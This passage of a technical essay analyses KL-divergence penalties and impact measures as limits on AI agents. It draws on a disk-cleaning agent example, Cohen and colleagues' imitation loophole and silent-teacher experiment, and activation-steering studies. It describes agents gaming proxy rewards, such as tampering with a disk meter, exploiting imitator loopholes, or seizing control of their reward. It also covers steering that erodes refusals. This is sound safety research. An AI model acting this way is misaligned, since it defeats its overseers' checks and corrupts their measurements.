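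A measure that counts only losses then becomes far too lenient. Scraping along the barrier is better than crashing, so it may incur no penalty. A measure that also counts gains can do worse by penalizing the action that prevents the crash. Suppose that braking now is the only way to avoid a collision, and that there are ten auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the car survives and 0.01 if it doesn't. Attainable utility preservation divides the total change by what the agent could still achieve after doing nothing, so the penalty for braking is λ × 9.9/0.1, or 99λ. The penalty for doing nothing and crashing is zero. A large enough reward for arriving safely could outweigh the penalty for braking, but then the passengers' protection comes from the reward, despite the impact measure.

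Looking further ahead doesn't necessarily help. Some versions account for delayed effects by comparing two simulated futures in which the agent takes no further action. Krakovna and colleagues call these inaction rollouts. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that jumps can't plan its landing in such a simulation. Similarly, a safe lane change would end in a crash in the simulation because nobody steers afterwards.

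A reference policy works much better here than doing nothing, because a competent driver brakes. It also works better for insulin dosing. Giving no insulin is dangerous for many people with diabetes, and the experiments with simulated patients sensibly used a standard controller as the reference. An impact measure could also take its baseline from a safe policy instead of from inaction, but Lindner and colleagues warn that designing such a policy from expert knowledge takes time and isn't always feasible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control tasks as an open problem.

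### Damage that is already done

In the third case, the agent deleted the backup an hour ago. If the reference policy would have deleted it in 1% of runs, a policy that always deletes it incurs a penalty of 4.6 nats at that step. From then on, the penalty compares the agent's actions with what the reference would do with the backup already gone. The 4.6 nats remain in the run's total regardless of what the agent does later.

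The penalty can even discourage repairs. Suppose the backup is missing, a copy exists at another site, and the reference policy would restore the backup from that copy 5% of the time. A policy that always restores it incurs another 3.0 nats of penalty, while one that never does incurs another 0.05.

The stepwise inaction baseline also lacks the backup, so it gives the agent no reason to restore it. The starting-state and inaction baselines would encourage the repair because they keep penalising the agent until the backup is restored. However, the same incentive can lead to offsetting, where the agent undoes the good results of its task.

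Delayed damage is even harder to handle. Krakovna and colleagues note that if an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the stepwise baseline will already include the broken vase by the time it breaks. Inaction rollouts solve this by predicting the break when the agent puts the vase down. A KL penalty makes no such prediction. The penalty for putting the vase on the belt depends only on how often the reference policy would do the same, so it reflects the danger only if the reference policy's behaviour reflects it.

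When the reference is a language model, earlier behaviour also affects its predictions. After a long transcript of careless work, the model may reasonably predict more of it, in which case further carelessness adds little divergence. Cohen and colleagues found an example of this and explained theoretically why it may be hard to avoid.

### A model of a trusted person

In language-model training, the reference policy is usually a model that imitates many people, rather than a trusted person. A policy can have a small KL divergence from this model and still have an infinite divergence from the people it imitates, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

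Better imitation does not fully solve the problem. Cohen, Bengio, Hutter and Russell prove that even an ideal imitator must assign some probability to behaviour its demonstrator would never show. Their imitator is Bayesian and considers every program that might be generating the demonstrator's actions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. The imitator then adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicts what the demonstrator does. This method, called Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed exactly, but it is a standard model of very careful, open-minded prediction.

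The theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before. Let U be the score that the agent maximises, and let v be any target below the best average score it could achieve. Once E happens, some policy scores above v on average, and its divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's life is at most

$$\Delta \ln 2 \text{ nats}, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d$$

K stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and ξ is the probability that the imitator's model gave to everything that has happened so far. The constant d covers the code for searching through plans. (The printed theorem divides Δ by log 2. The weight of 2^−Δ in the argument below implies multiplying by it instead, which gives a limit about half as large.)

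The proof works by modifying programs:

1. Take any program that predicts the person. Write a second program that behaves identically until E happens and then follows a near-optimal policy for U.
2. The second program needs at most Δ extra bits, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
3. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data about the person can change the ratio of their weights.
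4. When E does happen, the modified programs together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it.

The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is then at most Δ ln 2, so its average, the divergence, is also at most Δ ln 2. Because the proof bounds every ratio and not only the average, switching to a Rényi divergence of any order would leave the same loophole.

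An agent can use this loophole by imitating the reference, which uses none of the agent's budget, until something simple and unprecedented happens. Even reaching the billionth action qualifies, since it is unprecedented and takes very few bits to describe. More training data makes the simplest event still to come more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

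Δ would probably be at least hundreds of bits for a program that searches through plans, so the theorem doesn't show that a budget of 10 nats is unsafe. But the bound stays the same however long the agent runs. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, which over a million actions averages less than a thousandth of a nat per action.

The theorem also proves only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it. A near-optimal policy is dangerous only if the score is wrong in the relevant way. Cohen and colleagues worry about the case where an agent can get the maximum reward permanently by taking control of the system that issues it.

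### Why total variation is worse

These problems don't mean that developers should use total variation distance instead. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a total variation constraint, the best policy raises an action's probability only if the action is optimal for the proxy reward. Moving 10% of the probability uses the same amount of total variation wherever it goes, so the best policy moves all of it to the highest-scoring action.

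In the essay example, the reference policy gives extravagant praise 1% of the time. With a total variation limit of 0.1, the best policy moves ten percentage points from brief comments to praise, raising praise to 11%. The KL-penalised policy at β = 2 raised it only to 3%.

### The teacher who stopped talking

To see whether anything similar happens with a real model, Cohen and colleagues had an agent play a teacher in a written conversation. The student was Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that had not been further trained to follow instructions, and the same model was also the teacher's reference policy. After each student reply, the agent earned between 0 and 1 point, depending on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

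An ordinary penalty per nat was hard to tune. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. The researchers therefore built the budget into the agent's network, so that the agent could never exceed 10 or 20 nats in total per conversation. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward.

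With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5 points, and empty turns leave room for many more replies. The agent used much of its budget at the start to establish the pattern. After several empty turns, the reference policy also gave empty turns a high probability, so continuing added very little divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the same strategy worked less well because the budget was too small to guarantee that the teacher's replies stayed empty.

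GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations without knowing anything about the teacher's reward:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15% to 85% | 29% to 71% |
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11% to 89% | 4% to 96% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 18% to 82% | 14% to 86% |

Doubling the length of the conversation without changing the total budget halved the divergence per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

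A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the reference policy does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model had learned from. Their doubt seems plausible, but nobody measured how often such silences occur in the training data.

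The experiment supports the theory's claim that an imitator doesn't readily rule out simple behaviour and that an agent can exploit this. It doesn't confirm the rest. The theorem relies on behaviour being simple because it is optimal for the reward, but silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral isn't an exact Bayesian imitator, the agent didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and the resulting teacher was rude, not catastrophic. There was also no trusted teacher for comparison, since Mixtral had learned from a huge mixture of texts.

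No one appears to have published a rerun of the experiment, although Cohen and colleagues presented the work at a conference in July 2025 and much stronger models are now available. A useful test would train the reference on a known group of teachers, so that researchers could measure the agent's divergence from both the teachers and the reference. A LessWrong commenter compared the result to adversarial images, where a tiny change to a picture fools a classifier. The commenter suggested checking whether a summary of the conversation also looks normal, since a strange conversation with low divergence may still have a strange summary.

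### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. It keeps only the programs that are still reasonably plausible explanations of the person's behavior, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those programs gives it, instead of averaging over all the programs that might explain the behavior.

Suppose three models of a system administrator are still plausible. Under these models, the chance of deleting the backup is 10%, 1% and 0%, and the chance of clearing the cache is 90%, 99% and 100%. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest number for each action, which is 0% for the backup and 90% for the cache. The remaining 10% is the probability that it asks a human for help.

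The precise rule keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. If α is small enough, the true model of the person will, with high probability, always be among those kept. The imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so a policy's divergence from the person is at most its divergence from the imitator:

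$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \text{person}) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \text{pessimistic imitator})$$

An agent kept within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person, so it can't do anything the person would never do. The modified programs in the earlier proof no longer help, because one plausible model that assigns an action zero probability is enough to exclude it.

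The guarantee has serious drawbacks. If the plausible models disagree completely, no action is available and the agent has to ask. Requests become rarer over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but the probability can fall almost as slowly as one over the cube root of the number of steps. After a million steps, the agent might still ask about once in every hundred steps. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation. One option is to train several models and take the lowest probability, but where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

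The method may also rule out much of what people want from AI. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. We might reward a program for curing malaria even if it took some steps that no person would have thought of. Another commenter replied that rewards don't always extend to new situations any better than normal behaviour does, but conceded that normal behaviour isn't necessarily safe. The objection is strong for scientific research but much weaker for freeing disk space, which requires little originality.

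*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies caution to the reward instead. Removing the KL penalty made the trained policy much worse with an ordinary reward model but better with the pessimistic one. This result doesn't test the pessimistic imitator, and a cautious score may still omit the backup.

### References that are too sure of themselves

Cohen's imitator leaves the agent too much freedom in unfamiliar situations. Real references can have the opposite fault and be extremely confident about situations they have never seen. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), Rudner, Lu and colleagues found this in references trained to imitate experts at tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand.

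In these tasks an action is a set of continuous numbers, and the reference gives a bell curve for each one. Suppose the new policy's curve has the same standard deviation σ as the reference's, but the two averages differ by m. The divergence is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{m^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

For example, a driving model trained only on dry roads might encounter ice, where the safe steering angle is one degree from its prediction. If the prediction's standard deviation σ is one degree, the penalty for steering at the safe angle is 0.5 nats, but if σ is a tenth of a degree, it is 50 nats. The penalty is a hundred times larger in the second case, even though the model's prediction is no better.

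Rudner and colleagues found that σ tended to collapse in this way. Training rewards the reference for predicting the experts' actions in situations that appear in the data, but nothing rewards it for being uncertain in other situations, so σ kept shrinking there. As σ approaches zero, the penalty and its gradient can grow without limit, which made learning slow and unstable.

Setting a minimum value for σ keeps the numbers finite, but the penalty still pulls the agent towards a bad prediction. A distribution with heavier tails reduced the problem, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, solved it. Agents with a Gaussian process as the reference policy learned substantially better on a range of movement and hand-manipulation tasks.

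This remedy is in some tension with Cohen's argument. A reference that accurately represents its uncertainty weakens the penalty in unfamiliar situations. That is good if the reward is right, because the agent can discover how to drive on ice, but it also lets the agent exploit a wrong reward. Representing uncertainty accurately is therefore not enough to make a reference safe. The designers also have to decide whether an uncertain agent should explore or ask for help.

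### A reference that moves

Developers can also weaken a good reference by replacing it. *RefineFly* (2026), a two-stage training method for drones that follow instructions, uses the policy from the end of the first stage as the reference for the second. Several recipes for language models reset their references repeatedly. Each stage then permits a small divergence from the previous stage's final policy.

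These steps can add up to much more than the sum of their budgets. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-million probability under the original model, and each round has a KL budget of 0.1 nats. The table gives the highest probability the disaster can reach in two cases: when the reference is reset after every round, and when the original reference stays in place with the same total budget.

| Rounds | Total budget (nats) | Reference reset each round | Original reference kept |
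|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 8.7% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 44% | 4.1% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 86% | 6.0% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 100% | 7.8% |

This also happens because the divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Making a rare event common takes a large log-ratio, but after each reset the event is less rare, so the next increase takes less divergence.

The table shows the worst case. A policy that simply follows its reward drifts too. In the essay example, four rounds at β = 2 raised praise to 54%, and ten rounds raise it to 99.8%. According to Huang and colleagues, if every round finds its exact optimum, the average reward after k rounds falls short of the maximum by at most

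$$\frac{\beta \ln C}{k}$$

where C is the number of samples the original model needs, on average, to produce a best response. For the essays, C is 100. The original reference therefore affects how long the policy takes to reach the maximum of the reward, but not whether it gets there. Huang and colleagues present this as an advantage, which it is if the reward is correct. With a proxy reward, it means that resets eventually remove the protection the original reference provided.

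Practical advice reflects this trade-off. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failed training runs, describes cases where the reward rises steadily while divergence from the original model keeps growing and performance on separate tests falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. It warns that refreshing the reference changes what the divergence measures. To stay near the base model, it recommends keeping the original reference and either raising β or stopping earlier. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), by contrast, the researchers reset the reference when progress stalled or the divergence suddenly rose. This restored stability, but it also reset the measured divergence to zero when it might have been a warning.

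Moving the reference is less risky if developers also update the reward. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training, each time collecting new preferences about the latest model's answers and retraining the reward model. The gap between this proxy and a larger gold reward model generally shrank. Still, starting every round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable approach. When each round continued from the previous policy, divergence accumulated, and a policy that had overoptimised in the second round did not recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy had only 410 million parameters and the KL penalty was very weak, so larger models with stronger penalties may recover better.

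Resets performed better in other experiments. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that they raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78%. The advantage was less consistent in a broader instruction-following test, where a three-billion-parameter model won 49% of comparisons with resets and 53% with a fixed reference. Developers have good reasons to try resets, but they could not tell from a summarisation score that an agent had become more willing to delete backups. Developers who reset the reference can still keep a copy of the original model and measure the total divergence from it.

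## Divergence as a measure of side effects on the model itself

Researchers who modify language models also talk about side effects, but they mean unwanted changes in the model's other behaviour. If a developer adjusts a model to write shorter answers and it also gets worse at arithmetic, that is a side effect, even if nobody relies on a wrong sum. One way to measure such changes is to give the original and modified models inputs unrelated to the adjustment and calculate the KL divergence between their output distributions. The divergence is then explicitly an impact measure, with the original model as the baseline.

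### How activation steering works

A language model represents each token of text as a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers that end in probabilities for the next token. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs. Developers collect examples of a behaviour they want and of one they don't, run both sets through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer. Subtracting the average for the unwanted examples from the average for the wanted ones gives a steering vector v. The developers then add a multiple k of this vector to the activations h at that layer:

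$$h' = h + k\,v$$

In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) made a harmlessness vector from pairs of replies to harmful requests, one refusing and one complying, and added it at layers 2 to 22 of Llama-2-chat-7B. Such steering needs no retraining, and developers can switch it on for a single request. But vectors strong enough to change the model's behaviour also made its ordinary answers worse, in some cases by about as much as if its original training had used half the computation. This is not surprising, because the model never encountered such activations during training.

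### Training a model to tolerate steering

To reduce this damage, Stickland and colleagues trained the model so that its outputs under steering stayed close to the original model's outputs without steering. They called the method KL-then-steer. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{v,\,x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{v}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{orig}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where π_v is the model in training with vector v added, and x is almost always an ordinary, harmless request. The training program picks vectors and strengths at random. It also leaves some batches unsteered, so that the model still works normally when steering is off. After training, the developers would steer the model only on requests that a classifier flags as suspicious.

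The best version prevented 44% of the successful attempts to get around the original model's safety training. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and helpfulness, fell by only 1.5%.

This training could have canceled the effect of steering on every input, including the harmful requests steering was meant for, but steering still worked on those requests. Stickland and colleagues attribute this to the requests being unlike the general questions used in training. The method therefore works only because low divergence on one kind of input does not carry over to another. This would be a problem for a developer who tested a model on general questions and hoped that its behavior on other inputs had stayed the same.

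### Limiting the strength of a vector

Developers usually choose the strength of a steering vector by trial and error. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, calculate it from a cap on divergence instead. Their vector makes a model's written reasoning shorter, and they require that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{steered}) \le \varepsilon = 0.001 \text{ nats}$$

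for the next token. They take activations from 50 mathematics problems and measure how much a small push along the vector changes the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. The median result is the sensitivity a. They also estimate how quickly the sensitivity changes as the push gets stronger. If it hardly changes, their formula for the largest permitted strength reduces to about

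$$k_{\max} \approx \frac{2\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{a}$$

At this strength, steering changes the odds between any two possible next tokens by at most about 9%. Yet it shortened the reasoning of the model QwQ-32B by 51% on one set of mathematics problems and 46% on another, without lowering accuracy. This effect is surprisingly large for such a small change, so either many small shifts added up or the true divergence was often above the cap.

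Both explanations are plausible. The cap applies to one token at a time, so an answer of 6,000 tokens could accumulate 6 nats. Since a is a median, up to half of the sampled activations may have been more sensitive than the formula assumes. The calculation also used only mathematics problems, so it doesn't limit how much the same vector changes the model's answers to medical questions, for example.

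### The least invasive steering

In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose a separate steering vector for each position in a response, applied just before the model calculates its logits. Their program samples a batch of responses to the user's prompt, scores them with a reward model, adjusts the vectors to favour the higher-scoring ones, and repeats the process with the adjusted vectors. The objective is the usual reward minus a KL penalty, but the policy can change only through steering.

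The exact gradient of that penalty is hard to estimate, because changing one token also changes what the model writes later. Entesari and colleagues replace the penalty with a quadratic approximation:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_t u_t^{\top} F_t\, u_t$$

Here R is the reward, u_t is the vector at position t and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The matrix F_t measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to steering in each direction. For given preceding text, u_t^⊤F_t u_t equals the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the reference's probabilities. A vector that raises every logit equally changes no probabilities, so its penalty is zero.

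They prove that this approximation has nearly the same gradient as the true KL penalty when the vectors are small, but warn that it may be inaccurate for large ones. It can be far off for rare tokens. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of one in a million, and steering adds 14 to its logit. The token's probability rises to 55%, and the KL divergence is 6.9 nats, but the quadratic approximation gives only 0.0001.

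The method, called MISVO, did well in the experiments. It had the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, though one of these was a tie with best-of-n sampling. On programming problems, it raised the share of tests passed by a 1.2-billion-parameter model from 70.3% with best-of-n to 73.9%. For the same model, the researchers compared several methods on 100 conversational prompts:

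| Method | Reward | Size of steering vectors | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| Steering with no penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Steering with a direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Steering with a penalty on vector size | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| Best of 256 responses | 8.89 | None | Not measured |

MISVO's vectors were only 28% smaller than those trained without a penalty, but the divergence was 71% lower. The size of a vector is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes the output. Oddly, the direct KL penalty led to more divergence than its approximation. Noisy gradients may be the reason, although Entesari and colleagues do not claim to have identified the cause.

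"Minimally invasive" is relative. Choosing the best of 256 responses diverges by at most about 4.5 nats, about a tenth of MISVO's 47.5. The comparison is rough because MISVO's figure was measured on text written by the unsteered model, which leaves out how steering changes the context for later tokens. The same reward model also both guided the search and graded the conversational responses, so the higher rewards may not reflect what people would prefer.

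### Refusals that weakened by accident

Steering a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its safety training. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from entirely harmless data to make models more helpful or better at following a format. The vectors also made three open models less likely to refuse harmful requests. The steered models diverged from the unsteered ones mostly in the first few tokens of the reply.

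Averaging divergence over a whole reply can easily hide a change concentrated in the first few tokens. If those tokens contribute 3 nats in a 600-token reply and the rest almost nothing, the average is only about 0.005 nats per token, even though the opening words may determine whether the rest of the reply is a refusal.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, found a similar side effect when they steered models to be more willing to accept correction. One steering vector raised the intended preference in Gemma-3-4B from 77% to 80%, but it also raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 11% to 42%.

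To fix this, they replace the part of the model that receives the steering, which is one layer's multilayer perceptron, a block that transforms the activations. The replacement is a transcoder, a much wider network that approximates the same computation with only a few units active at a time. They hope this will make it easier to separate behaviours that shared units in the original block.

They train the transcoder together with a trial steering vector. The training rewards the intended behaviour when steering is on and penalises KL divergence from the original model on harmful requests. It also penalises divergence when steering is off. The researchers then discard the trial vector and fit an ordinary one to the modified model. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from three datasets that the training had not used:

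| Model | No steering | Original model, steered | Model with transcoder, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.4% | 42.5% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2% | 20.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.9% | 35.0% | 12.9% |

The intended preference was almost unchanged in the smaller Gemma model and rose in the other two. This is good evidence that keeping divergence low on a sample of inputs can protect behavior on similar inputs outside the sample. It doesn't show that the transcoder protects unrelated abilities, such as medical knowledge. In KL-then-steer, the protection did not extend from general questions to harmful requests, so it seems to depend heavily on how similar other inputs are to the chosen ones.

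### Does divergence predict forgetting?

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether KL divergence predicts how much a model forgets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates answers from another source. They tried dozens of settings and tested the trained models on six unrelated benchmarks.

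At the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting, even without a KL penalty. The best predictor of forgetting was the divergence from the original model on the *new* task's inputs. If this held generally, developers could estimate the damage to old abilities without listing and testing them all.

To study the relation more closely, Shenfeld and colleagues trained small networks to recognise pictures of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. They then trained the networks further on the digits alone and measured how well they still recognised clothing. For each possible predictor, they fitted a curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounted for:

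| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, new model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in the network's weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |

For the language models, the original-first divergence had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noisy measurements, which is possible but unproven. The results for the small networks include many checkpoints from the same training runs. Because divergence and forgetting both tend to grow during a run, including these checkpoints probably makes the relation look stronger than it would across unrelated runs.

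A more direct test used supervised fine-tuning on correct answers chosen to be as close as possible to the original model's distribution. Networks trained this way forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning. This supports the view that the final distribution matters more than the training method, at least in this small example.

The order of the two models deserves some care. The predictor puts the original model first, while the penalty in reinforcement learning puts the new model first. So does the theorem that Shenfeld and colleagues offer as an explanation. It says that, under idealised conditions and with pass-or-fail rewards, reinforcement learning converges to the perfect policy with the smallest new-first divergence. The two orders performed almost equally well in the small networks, but they can differ greatly in other cases:

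| Change | Original first (nats) | New first (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the backup in 10% of runs, up from one in a million | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| Deletes the backup in 10% of runs, up from one in a trillion | 0.11 | 2.44 |
| Never uses a method that it used to use half the time | Infinite | 0.69 |

The original-first order detects lost behaviour well, so it is a natural measure of forgetting, but it is nearly insensitive to how unusual a new behaviour is. A developer worried about new dangerous behaviour should therefore put the modified model first. KL-then-steer does this, while the strength cap and the transcoder training put the original model first.

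### Weaker results elsewhere

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but its evidence for divergence as the explanation is weaker. Across its models, methods and tasks, the correlation between original-first divergence and forgetting was 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27. Some results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model show how misleading the number can be:

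| Training | New task | Divergence (nats) | Average drop on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the original model's own correct answers | Multiple-choice questions | 3.0 | 14.0% |
| Supervised, on a stronger model's answers | Multiple-choice questions | 9.2 | 11.9% |
| Supervised, on a stronger model's answers | Following instructions | 47.8 | 6.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Arithmetic puzzles | 34.9 | 0.9% |

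Tasks with longer answers tend to produce larger divergences, which may explain part of the mismatch. But the two multiple-choice runs used the same task, and the one with less divergence forgot more. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most of the experiments. The paper instead credits training on answers that the current model has just produced, as reinforcement learning does.

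*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines models' internal circuits because output divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but learned the new task more slowly.

Adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning has had mixed results. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a small penalty, combined with training on text resembling the model's earlier data, reduced forgetting more than sevenfold without slowing progress on the new task. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the benefit depended on the model. Training on invented news articles lowered a 3-billion-parameter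 Qwen model's math score from 37 to 24 without a KL penalty, but only to 36 with one. The same training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's instruction-following score from 85 to 68 without the penalty and to 65 with it.

A rising divergence is still a useful warning within a single set-up. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as fine-tuned models moved further from their starting points. There is much weaker evidence for a universal threshold below which a model forgets nothing important.

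### Changes that standard scores miss

Divergence measures the size of a change but doesn't describe it. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing changes in words. The original and modified models answer the same prompts, and another language model sees about 20 pairs of answers on a similar topic. It proposes a difference, for example that one version is more evasive. A further model then uses the proposed difference to try to tell which version wrote each of a set of new, unlabeled answers. The method keeps only the descriptions that pass a statistical test, corrected for the large number tested.

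One experiment used a method for editing facts directly in a model's weights to make ten changes to Llama-3-8B. A standard test that compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token found almost no change in the model's attitudes, but its longer answers were noticeably different. The edited model often drifted into politics involving Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, probably because some of the edits concerned related facts. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception.

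The KL divergence on those yes-or-no tokens would also have been close to zero. The divergence over the full answers might have shown that the model had changed, but not that it had become fixated on Albania or more tolerant of deception.

The method still depends on the choice of prompts. When Pope and colleagues tested a model trained to forget Harry Potter, they found no reliable differences with 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, but about ten with 50 groups of prompts that asked the model to complete passages about people and other subjects. They also warn that the method is based on typical answers and may miss rare failures.

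### From tested inputs to untested ones

Low average divergence on test inputs limits the average divergence in real use if the two sets of inputs overlap enough. Suppose the average divergence on the test distribution is ε, and no input is more than M times as common in real use as in the tests. Divergence is never negative, so the average divergence in real use is at most Mε.

For example, a company might steer its disk-space agent to write shorter logs, test it on general requests, and measure an average divergence of 0.001 nats. If requests to free disk space make up one in 1,000 of the test distribution but all of the agent's real work, M is 1,000 and the bound is one nat. When the steered model is the first argument of the divergence, one nat is enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to 9.5%. If the test distribution includes no requests to free disk space, there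 is no bound.

Even the average of 0.001 is hard to verify. A random sample of 1,000 test requests has a 37% chance of containing no request to free disk space. In that case, the measured divergence could be zero even if steering had completely changed how the agent handles disks.

When the tests cover the agent's real work and the divergence is measured over whole runs, including every command, the earlier bound on outcomes also applies. Low divergence then limits new damage to the server, including kinds that a benchmark would not check. It does not limit damage that the original model already does.

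## What combining the two would require

An impact penalty can reduce harm that the reference policy already does, and a KL penalty can limit new harm that the impact measure overlooks. This is a good reason to want both, and the disk-space agent is simple enough that we can calculate the effect of combining them.

### The disk-space agent with both penalties

Suppose the reference policy clears the cache in 60% of runs (plan A) and deletes the backup in 5% (plan C). Once in a million runs it clears the cache and writes its log in Latin (plan B), and once in 100 million it tampers with the disk meter (plan D). In the other 35% it frees no space.

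The proxy reward is 5 points for clearing the cache, in either language. Deleting the backup earns 9 because the backup is larger than the cache, and tampering with the meter earns 20 because the meter can then show any number. β is 1. The impact measure compares the company's files, but not the meter, with how they were before the run and subtracts 10 points if the backup is gone.

| Plan | Proxy reward | Reference | KL penalty only | Impact penalty only | Both |
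|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear the cache | 5 | 60% | 17.8% | 0% | 94.5% |
| B: the same, log in Latin | 5 | 0.0001% | 0.00003% | 0% | 0.0002% |
| C: delete the backup | 9 | 5% | 81.1% | 0% | 0.02% |
| D: tamper with the meter | 20 | 0.000001% | 1.0% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Other | 0 | 35% | 0.07% | 0% | 0.4% |

A KL penalty alone handles meter tampering well, but the best policy still deletes the backup in 81% of runs. The reference policy deletes it fairly often, so the penalty is too small to outweigh the four extra points. With only an impact penalty, which handles backup deletion well, the agent always tampers with the meter because that plan has the highest score and no measured impact.

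Together, the two penalties produce the intended plan in about 95% of runs, which is a big improvement. But the agent tampers with the meter five times as often as under the KL penalty alone, because the impact penalty moves probability from deleting the backup to the other plans, in proportion to the probability they already had. A company that runs the agent 500 times a year would lose a backup about once in ten years and get a false meter reading about 26 times a year.

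Plan B is harmless, but the agent almost never follows it. When the agent clears the cache, it writes 600,000 ordinary logs for every Latin one, the same ratio as the reference policy. To get Latin logs in half of these runs, the company would have to add 13.3 points to the reward for each run with a Latin log, which is more than the penalty for losing the backup.

### One wrong score

The good result in the last column depends heavily on how wrong the score for tampering is. The next table changes only that number and keeps both penalties:

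| Proxy reward for tampering | Clears the cache | Tampers with the meter |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 99.3% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 94.5% | 5.1% |
| 23 | 47.7% | 52.1% |
| 26 | 4.4% | 95.6% |

Nobody at the company would know which row applied, because the score depends on what number the agent chooses to write. If tampering earns 20 points, doubling β to 2 cuts it to 0.003% of runs, but if it earns 40, the agent tampers in 39% of runs.

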